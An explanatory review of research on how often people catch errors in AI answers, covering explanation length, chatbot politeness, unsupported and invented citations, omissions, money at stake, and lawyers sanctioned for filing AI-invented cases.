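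The same experiment also compared Wikipedia texts with ChatGPT texts of about the same length, and each person read two of each. People found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging and read them slightly faster, but didn't rate them as more competent or trustworthy. However, the topics were uncontroversial, and typical ratings for competence and trustworthiness were already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for clearer prose to raise them.

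### Longer explanations

Length can also make an answer look well informed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct, using only what the AI had written. The questions came from academic tests and trivia collections, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated.

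In the experiment on length, 179 people saw three kinds of answer. The shortest gave the answer and how sure the AI was of it, in about 9 words. The middle version added a brief reason and was 24 to 34 words long, depending on the model. The longest was 64 to 115 words. The AI's answer to a given question was the same in all three versions, and each person saw only one of them.

People were more confident in longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the shortest answers, and the data favored no difference between them.

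Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. They offer two possible reasons why wrong answers come with convincing explanations. One is that the raters whose preferences shape a model's training tend to favor longer explanations. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever explanation makes that answer look most likely, even if it is wrong.

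If length raises confidence without changing sensitivity, people will miss more errors but also reject fewer right answers. Suppose readers start with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a criterion of 0.8, and longer explanations raise the criterion to 1.1, so that readers need more doubt before they reject anything. The miss rate rises from 75% to 84%, while the false-alarm rate falls from 18% to 11%. What this does to accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong:

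| | Shorter explanations | Longer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 75% | 84% |
| Right answers rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Correct judgments if 10% of answers are wrong | 77% | 82% |
| Correct judgments if 50% of answers are wrong | 54% | 53% |

These figures are only an illustration, but they show that longer explanations could improve people's judgments overall when most answers are right, even though people would miss more errors.

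The experiment was also a weak test of whether length hides errors. Its participants knew so little that they could hardly spot errors at any length, so longer explanations couldn't make them much worse at it. When they chose their own answers to the academic questions, they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

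Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the AI sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of whether the answer was right. People relied on this wording when rating the answers, which would have pushed their scores toward chance at every explanation length. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the scores were slightly better, at 0.59 to 0.60. Experimenters can only find out whether long or fluent explanations hide errors if their readers know the subject well enough to catch some of them.

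### A polite chatbot that misled fewer people

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, measured error detection by people's behavior. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard four-option questions. Of these, 68 had a neutral chatbot, 52 a polite one and 76 no AI. Both chatbots gave planted errors on nine randomly chosen questions, and each error matched one of the four options. For example, when asked who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, a chatbot might name the real architect, Julia Morgan, or an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. After each question, students learned whether their answer was correct.

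Pak and colleagues expected the polite chatbot to make students more cautious, because Guyton and colleagues had found that people relied more on less polite machines. An earlier flight simulator experiment that Pak and colleagues cite gave reason to expect politeness to make errors more harmful. In it, Parasuraman and Miller found that people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation, and performed about as well with it.

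It did. Students chose the chatbot's wrong answer on 25% of questions with the neutral version and 20% with the polite one. These must be shares of all 30 questions. If they and the matching figures for right answers were shares of the nine wrong and 21 right answers, the polite group could have scored at most 67% on the quiz, and it scored 69%. Converting them gives approximate rates for each type of answer:

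| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed (miss rate) | 83% | 67% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 9% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Criterion | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |

On average, students with the polite chatbot rejected three of the nine wrong answers, compared with one and a half for the neutral group. They rejected right answers only slightly more often than the neutral group, and that difference was not statistically significant. So they seem to have become both more suspicious and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pak and colleagues call the improvement in sensitivity modest, but they appear to have calculated their published scores from shares of all 30 questions, which makes both groups look better at detection than they were and the gap look smaller.

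The polite group gained only about one point on the quiz partly because it followed slightly fewer right answers and partly because a student who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong option. Both groups did far better than students without AI, who got 39% right.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally for trust, expertise and the quality of their answers, although one misled them less often. Measuring only credibility would have shown no effect of politeness. Liao and Sundar found a change in credibility, but their experiment can't show whether people became worse at detecting errors.

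Guyton and colleagues suggested that an impolite tone may lower people's confidence in their own ability, making them rely on the machine. That doesn't seem to explain the quiz results, because both groups of students rated their own knowledge about equally. Pak and colleagues think students paid more attention to the polite chatbot. Those who used it found the quiz more mentally demanding (4.71 versus 3.75), which suggests they read its answers more carefully.

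The wording itself may have forced them to. Pak and colleagues had an AI rewrite each neutral answer with two polite phrases. In the example they give, they also told it to be "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry". The results were stiff. The polite answer about Julia Morgan opens with "With respect", for no apparent reason, and the false one about Fabbroni ends with "New light on his forgotten instrumental credit warrants polite further inquiry." That sentence is harder to read than the neutral version, and it suggests that the story might not be settled.

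If the other rewrites were similar, the "polite" chatbot was formal and awkward rather than friendly. The result then doesn't conflict with the findings on Liao and Sundar's chatty health assistant or on Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot, whose wrong answers drew more agreement than a neutral chatbot's. It would also support the view that smooth prose hides errors, since students caught more of them when the prose was clumsier. Pak and colleagues suggest that students may instead have paid more attention because a polite chatbot was new to them, in which case the benefit would fade as they got used to it. An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both the polite and neutral chatbots in smooth and awkward prose.

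## Which errors users miss most often

Users probably miss an error most often when they would have to open a source to find it, and least often when it is visible in the answer. Strong evidence supports only part of this ranking, because few experiments show the same readers different types of error.

### What a reader needs to catch an error

Readers can catch some errors, such as contradictions within an answer, from the answer alone. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested a system that answers scientists' questions about research papers. One answer about four papers mentioned "a central theme in all three papers". A reader can see that a paper is missing without knowing any physics.

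Other errors take background knowledge to notice. When a scientist asked the system what a diffractive optic is, it said the device modifies light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. This sounds like a textbook definition, but it leaves out diffraction, which is how a diffractive optic works. An optics specialist sees the mistake at once, but few other people would. The cargo figure with the seats up, which misled people in the SUV experiment, also looked fine to anyone who didn't know the car.

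Users can catch some errors only by opening the cited pages. A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview told her to keep the child awake. Agnoli and colleagues found that none of the cited pages included this advice. Opening them would have shown her that the advice came from somewhere else, but not whether it was good.

To notice an omission, a reader has to know what is missing. An engineer asked Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system how researchers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer described one test accurately and nothing in it looked wrong, but it left out the main test, which gave the team most of its lessons for improving the array.

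How easily a reader catches an error can depend on what they already know. The engineer knew about the missing test from working on the array, while anyone else would have had to read the paper. If the source itself is wrong, the reader needs a second source to catch the error.

### Ten scientists check answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and asked the system twelve questions about them. As they read the answers for the first time, they thought aloud and pointed out whatever seemed wrong. Then they went through 34 questions about specific types of error, such as invented citations.

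| Type of error | Scientists who noticed it unaided | Scientists who found it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out lower-level details | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Gave an incomplete definition | 6 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Confused sources and their content | 4 | 0 |
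| Ignored a whole section | 4 | 1 |
| Attributed information to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or misdefined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Left events out of a timeline | 0 | 1 |
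| Confused the order of events | 0 | 0 |

The last column seems to count only scientists who first noticed an error with the list, since all ten noticed a misinterpretation unaided and none is counted again in that column. If so, nine scientists found false citation details, eight of them only with the list. The accompanying text names only five of those eight, so the true number may be lower, but no other type of error shows as large an increase.

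The scientists knew enough to catch these errors. The system made up journal names, authors and page numbers for papers they had written or knew well, and one of them noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. The list gave them no new information about the papers and only reminded them to look at the citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that language models invent citations, or found the details too tedious to check in a two-hour session.

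The second pass added at most four scientists for any other type of error, so although rereading the answers could have turned up errors without any list, it probably doesn't explain the eight by itself.

Omissions show the opposite pattern. Eight scientists noticed unaided that an answer had missed the main point of a paper, and only one more did so with the list. This is reassuring only for people who ask about their own work. One of the scientists worried that readers who hadn't studied the paper closely would not realize that an answer had skipped an important section.

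The table shows how many people noticed each type of error, but nobody knows how many errors of each type the answers contained. The two zeros for the order of events could mean that the system made no such mistakes or that everyone overlooked them. Invented numbers, which one scientist noticed, may likewise have been rare or often overlooked. With only ten participants, a difference of one or two people between rows means little. The system also ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small model that is now old, so the results are better evidence of which errors people look for than of how often current tools make them.

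### Small errors and large ones

A false detail in a mostly correct answer is probably harder to notice than an answer that is wrong throughout. In one of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' examples, an answer said that a simulation differed from other results by up to 16%, when the source paper reported differences of 1% to 14%. The error is small enough that the answer still looks reasonable.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 560 people judged answers with small and large errors. The researchers had three AI models answer general questions in three versions, one correct, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination, and checked that the false versions were false. Each person rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 to 5.

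One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a Google search themselves, starting with an editable query that the researchers had typed in.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Correct answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
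| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor hallucinations only 0.32 points below correct ones. They rated answers with major hallucinations 0.97 points below correct ones, but the average rating was still in the middle of the scale, so people did not clearly reject even these answers.

Search results roughly doubled the gap between ratings of correct answers and ratings of answers with minor hallucinations, to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. For major hallucinations, the gap grew to 1.34 and 1.53 points, respectively. Ratings of correct answers didn't fall, so people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of all answers.

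In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, by contrast, searching made people more likely to believe false news. The quality of the search results may explain the difference. About 91% of the searches in Nahar and colleagues' experiment returned at least one correct answer, whereas people checking false news sometimes found unreliable sites that repeated it.

People rated answers with minor hallucinations about 3.4 out of 5, even though they usually had the right answer in front of them. These ratings can't be converted into miss rates, because the experiment didn't ask people to point out what was wrong, and someone who noticed one false detail in an otherwise correct answer might sensibly give it a 3 or a 4.

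The minor errors do seem to have puzzled people. Without search results, they rated their confidence in their own judgments at 3.91 for correct answers, 3.74 for major hallucinations and 3.53 for minor ones. People who enjoy demanding thinking gave lower accuracy ratings than others did to major hallucinations, but not to minor ones. They were still more confident in their judgments of all three kinds of answer, including those with minor hallucinations.

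People who searched for themselves were no better at spotting errors than people who read supplied search results. They did rate correct answers higher, although the two kinds of search results were about equally relevant and accurate. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust an AI that presents evidence for its own answer. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their judgments of correct answers and major hallucinations.

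Both groups with search results liked the AI less (about 3.3 out of 5) than the group without them did (3.55). A company that helps users find errors may therefore make its product less popular. The experiment doesn't measure how many people would search on their own, because one group had to search and the other got the results without asking.

### Errors that take work to test

An older experiment suggests that the effort of testing an answer also matters. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They missed 39% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers.

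Participants missed errors even though they had a human answer for comparison, could search the web, and all ran code from at least one answer. People who only want to get on with their work would probably miss more.

Some mistakes in ChatGPT's code were visible without running it, such as a loop set to continue only while a number was both less than 0 and greater than 10, which is impossible. The programmers more often overlooked mistakes that they could confirm only by running the code or reading long documentation. Kabir and colleagues report this as an observation and don't give separate miss rates for the two kinds.

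Such errors are hard to spot because wrong suggestions can be plausible. For example, a programmer asked why a web page wasn't showing its file upload option. ChatGPT suggested changing file paths and several other settings, while the human answer was to add the right identifier to the upload field. Everything ChatGPT suggested changing can cause upload problems, so a reader might have to try each suggestion to learn that none of them helps.

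Seven programmers said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations were logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and missing errors in it. With only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a real relation.

The 39% figure is now dated because the answers came from GPT-3.5. Of the 517 answers that Kabir and colleagues analyzed, 52% contained incorrect information. Current models write much better code, but a mistake that appears only when the program runs is still harder to find than an impossible loop.

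### Real citations that don't support the sentence

A link beside a sentence suggests that the linked page supports it. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews against the cited pages and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. That figure combines three kinds of failure:

- No cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%). An Overview stated that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.
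- A cited page contradicted the claim (2.7%). An Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with each other (1.4%). An Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, and its sources gave both 2023 and 2024.

These figures are shares of claims. Only 42% of Overviews had support for every claim, so a user who reads one in full will more often than not see at least one unsupported claim.

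The true rate may be lower than 11.0%, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The rate of unsupported statements seems to be much higher for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements with citations, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. They point out that their questions were harder than trending searches and that they used a different AI model to check support. They also seem to have compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview.

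Another 21% of the statements in the health Overviews were factual claims with no cited source for users to open. Overviews with no sources were more common for the riskiest questions (18%) than for the least risky ones (6%).

No experiment has measured how often ordinary users notice that a citation doesn't support a sentence. The best available evidence is Pew's finding that people almost never click the sources cited in an AI summary. A reader who knows the flight plan of Artemis II would catch the mistake about orbiting the Moon from the summary alone, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that someone who reads only the summary has no way to detect a contradiction with its sources. But readers can't tell that a claim is missing from every cited page without opening the pages.

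In the health audit, Overviews whose statements were better supported by their cited sources were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria, so a user who rejects every unsupported statement will reject some accurate ones. A citation that doesn't support its statement is still an error, because it leads the reader to believe the source contains evidence that it doesn't.

### References that don't exist

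Researchers publish papers with invented references, and lawyers have put invented cases in court filings. An invented reference should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a reader can usually expose it by searching for the title, without understanding the subject or reading a source.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references don't turn up, for instance because of formatting errors, so the researchers used the failure rate from before the spread of chatbots as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 this excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections of papers they studied, and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, which mostly covers the social sciences and law. They estimate that the four collections gained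 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Most of these papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. A reader who looks up two or three at random will probably find that they exist and may reasonably conclude that the rest do too.

Preprint moderators and journals don't catch many invented references either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, whose job isn't to check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there when the papers were published in journals.

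These figures don't measure how often chatbot users miss invented references, because they leave out every one that an author noticed and deleted before submitting the paper. Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints whose authors had already missed at least one untraceable reference, and those authors may be less careful than most. The figures do show that several readers can miss an error that any of them could have found in under a minute, probably because, as with the ten scientists, none of them looked.

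In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students most often reported faulty citations and invented information. But they could report only errors they had noticed, and a failed search for a cited title is easy to remember, so these may not be the errors users miss most often.

Checking may also become harder because Google Scholar can list an invented reference as a separate entry when several papers cite it. Someone who searches for the title may then take the entry as proof that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become more common since 2024. They add that real references that don't support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

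### What the answer leaves out

Omissions seem to be more common than false statements, at least in health answers. When Agnoli and colleagues compared Overviews with criteria written by physicians, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. The physicians wrote the criteria for slightly longer answers, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to a short summary.

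There are good reasons to expect that people usually miss common errors, but an error being common doesn't mean that they do. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

AI models that check other models' work miss omissions more often than added or changed facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from some clinical notes and added or changed facts in others. They then tested whether AI judges with access to the original conversation rated the flawed note lower than the intact one. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or changed facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

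The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The list gave them something specific to check, much as the list of error types did for the scientists and their citations. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the intact ones.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained planted errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly. If that range refers to the individual errors, 65% to 75% of the doctors missed each one. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor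 sent at least one reply that contained an error.

Fox and colleagues note that the doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. This is the best evidence against the idea that people miss omissions most often, although it comes from only four faulty drafts. The doctors also knew what a good reply should contain. Patients usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they are much less likely to notice that an important warning is missing.

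### From most to least often missed

No experiment has tested all these errors on the same people, so any ranking has to combine different kinds of evidence. The ranking below applies to someone who reads an AI answer on an unfamiliar subject and doesn't check it. Kabir and colleagues' 39% figure isn't ranked separately because it covers many types of error in code.

| Place | Type of error | Main reason for its place | How firm the place is |
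|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A real source that doesn't support the sentence | The reader has to open the source, and few people do | Moderate. It rests on how rarely people click, not on a test of detection. |
| 2 | An invented reference or false citation details | One scientist in ten noticed these unaided, and many survive publication | Moderate. The experiment was small, but the evidence from published papers points the same way. |
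| 3 | An important omission | A reader who doesn't know the subject has nothing to doubt | Weak. Doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and lay readers might miss them more often than anything else. |
| 4 | A small false detail in a mostly correct answer | People rated such answers almost as accurate as correct ones | Firm that it ranks above place 5, weak compared with places 1 to 3. |
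| 5 | A major false claim | People gave it clearly lower ratings, with or without search results | Firm that it ranks below place 4. |
| 6 | A contradiction or other flaw visible in the answer | Half of the scientists noticed a contradiction unaided, and the list added none | Weak. Only ten people took part, and nobody counted the contradictions they missed. |

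## Do people catch more errors when a mistake costs them?

People follow fewer wrong AI answers when a mistake costs them money, but in the main experiments on this, they still got about four in five questions wrong. Lawyers have more to lose, and some still file court papers citing cases an AI invented.

### Six film questions

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films. One was what color the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and another was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* (a blue Toyota). Text on the web rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make something up. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of the questions wrong. People typed their answers and could always suspend judgment by writing "I don't know"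 or leaving the box blank.

In study 1a, people who could consult the AI suspended judgment on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people who couldn't. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in study 1b, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three stored answers from the model instead of a live one. Suspended judgment fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

This drop may not be a mistake, since nothing was at stake and anyone who consults a source has something to write down. A friend who had seen the film might have had the same effect, but the experiments tested no other source.

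The loss of accuracy is more worrying. Among people in study 3 who had no money at stake, those without AI answered about 28 of every 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and suspended judgment on 32. Those with AI answered about 10 correctly and 88 incorrectly, and suspended judgment on 2. On balance, 30 of the 48 extra wrong answers replaced suspended judgments and 18 replaced right answers.

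People without money at stake seem to have copied the AI nearly every time. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the 18 stored answers as incorrect, but one said the turtle is green, which counted as correct. Another described a team's uniform as white with dark blue trim, when "white" alone was acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on whether graders accepted the uniform answer. In the three later experiments, people who had AI but no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

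### Ten cents an answer

In studies 2, 3 and 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" earned nothing. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents},$$

so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
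|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3, stakes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

In study 2, stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%. People with AI also asked for advice a little less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. But they hardly ever said "I don't know", and under the payment rule their answers lost them about 38 cents on average. Saying "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost them nothing. People without AI also guessed too much, but they lost only about 7 cents.

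The confidence ratings help explain why so few people with AI held back. Without stakes, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With stakes, the averages were 38 and 74. If we read 74 as a 74% chance of being right, people with AI would expect to gain almost 5 cents per question by answering. The payment rule gave people a reason to hold back when they were unsure, but most people with AI weren't. Money can make people look harder at an answer, but they can do that without knowing that the AI is bad at film details.

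### The prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect because a fluent answer would be hard to resist. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one condition depends on another.

Study 2 was a poor test of the prediction. Stakes had no significant effect on suspended judgment even without AI, so there was little effect for AI to weaken. The researchers suspected that people had forgotten the payment rule, which they saw only once, and that having to rate their confidence had encouraged them to guess. In study 3 they dropped the ratings and displayed the rule beside every question. Stakes then raised suspended judgment by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. In study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI and 6 with it. The interaction between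 stakes and AI was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments.

So people with AI still responded to the stakes. That counts against the strongest version of the view that people hand over their judgment, in which they ignore the consequences once they have an answer. But most of the gap between people with and without AI remained. In study 3, people with AI and money at stake suspended judgment on 8% of questions, while people with neither did so on 32%.

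Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI availability and stakes act largely independently. This is true in percentage points, but the estimates are so imprecise that either experiment could have missed a difference of several points. In relative terms, stakes had a much larger effect on people with AI. Their rate of suspended judgment in study 3 more than quadrupled, while the rate for people without AI rose by about a quarter. The data therefore don't support the prediction, but they also don't establish that the two influences are independent.

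Marcoccia and colleagues also conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity. The accuracy figures only partly support this. Stakes made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but still less accurate than people with neither AI nor stakes. Some people with AI may have been unwilling to make the effort for 10 cents, and others may have found the AI's answer convincing however hard they thought about it.

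### When the advice appears unasked

In study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, like an AI Overview above search results. The results were similar to study 3's, probably because people in study 3 had asked for advice on most questions (an average of 5.3 out of six without stakes and 4.5 with stakes).

Study 4 also helps explain why stakes improved accuracy. In studies 2 and 3, people with money at stake may have done better because they asked for advice less often. In study 4, everyone saw the advice every time, yet stakes still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, so people must have rejected some of the wrong answers they saw.

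Marcoccia and colleagues don't report a miss rate, but their data allow a rough estimate if we assume that people without money at stake copied all the advice, and that people who rejected it did as well as those who never saw it. The rise in correct answers then implies that people with money at stake rejected about 36% of the advice, while the rise in "I don't know" answers implies only about 15%. People are more likely to reject advice when they know the answer, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low. The miss rate with money at stake would then be somewhere between 64% and 85%.

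### Small sums, film trivia and a bad adviser

Turning a wrong answer into a right one was worth only 20 cents, or one minute's pay at $12 an hour. Someone who thought the AI was right three-quarters of the time would have expected to gain at most 5 cents from a check, or 15 seconds' pay. By the rule that a check should gain more than the checker's time is worth, accepting the answer was reasonable for anyone with that belief. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums, or a threat to people's reputations, might have had more effect.

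All six questions were about films, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The researchers expect the same result on any subject where an AI readily gives a confident answer, and they note that it held for both famous and obscure films. But consistency across films is weak evidence about medical or legal questions, which people may approach more cautiously from the start.

The model also did far worse than a current one would. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. People who copied those models would probably have scored higher than people without AI. The experiments measure how people treat wrong advice, and can't show whether relying on AI is a bad habit overall.

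Because almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't measure how often people reject good advice. People with money at stake may have become better at spotting errors, or just more suspicious of all advice. Shaw and Nave's participants did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they received feedback along with their rewards. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people looked anything up elsewhere, so some of the improvement they found may have come from web searches.

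### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who cite a case that doesn't exist risk much more than 10 cents. In June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute because both sides had cited AI-invented cases. She also barred two of them from practicing in her district for two years. The same month, a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) records that his brief contained AI hallucinations and that he had made false statements to the court about his use of AI.

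The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

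In one of the clearest examples, a lawyer filed more false citations when he already faced possible sanctions. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which the defendant's lawyer filed a brief with false citations. The other side noticed and told the court, which ordered the lawyer to explain why it shouldn't impose sanctions. His response to that order contained false citations too, and so did another brief.

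Skipping the check on legal citations is hard to defend as a sensible way to save time. Oregon courts have set fines of $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each false quotation, according to Gizmodo's *Attorney Hit With Historic Fine for Citing AI Generated Cases*. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a case takes a minute, so each lookup costs $5. If the court catches every fake, checking saves money when more than one citation in 100 is invented, even without counting the harm to the client. A lawyer might still skip the check if they think invented cases are rarer than that or that nobody will notice.

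Others check, but badly. In the Oregon case that Gizmodo reports, a lawyer's brief contained 15 fake citations and nine fake quotations. He told the judges that his staff had asked Google whether the cases were real and the answer was yes. The penalty came to $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000. His staff apparently made some effort to check, but they relied on another answer when they needed to find the cases themselves.

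Even people who would benefit from exposing an invented case can miss it. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over visits to a dog, in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without pointing them out, and the trial court didn't detect the hallucinations either.

### Why the count can't give a miss rate

Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many invented citations lawyers and litigants saw. Nobody knows that number because, as with invented references in scientific papers, the ones people notice and delete leave no public record. Suppose 5,000 filings contained invented citations and courts identified 2,334 of them. The database would look the same whether AI tools had put invented citations into 10,000 drafts and users missed them in half, or into 500,000 drafts and users missed them in 1%.

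The number of filings is uncertain too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The source of a fake can also be unclear. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that an English prosecutor's written decision cited a nonexistent case three times. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but didn't say how the citation had got there.

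A British tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, with 64% involving people representing themselves and 18% involving lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI and how often it gives them a false citation.

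Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described an "explosion" of incidents in 2025. Charlotin's figures then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with another 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline. If the tools invent half as many cases, half as many will reach the courts even if users check no more carefully than before.

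Errors may also be shifting toward kinds that judges are less likely to notice. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, and checking only that the case exists won't reveal this.

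## Do experts and experienced users catch more errors?

Experts probably catch more wrong AI answers than novices do, but doctors in trials still missed many errors in their own field. Frequent chatbot use seems to offer little protection against such errors, because frequent users know more about chatbots but also trust them more.

### What "experienced" can mean

A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has subject knowledge. Someone who has watched a few nature documentaries may feel familiar with animal intelligence but know little about it. Chatbot literacy means knowing how chatbots work and how they fail, for example that they can invent court cases. Trust is a general expectation that chatbots are reliable, whether or not the person knows much about them.

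People can be experts in a subject without understanding the AI tools they use. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a King's Counsel, a senior barrister, who apologized to the Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia because his submissions in a murder case had cited judgments that an AI invented. In early cases of this kind in the United States, lawyers repeatedly told judges they hadn't known that AI could fabricate information, or had thought the chatbot was something like Westlaw, a curated legal database.

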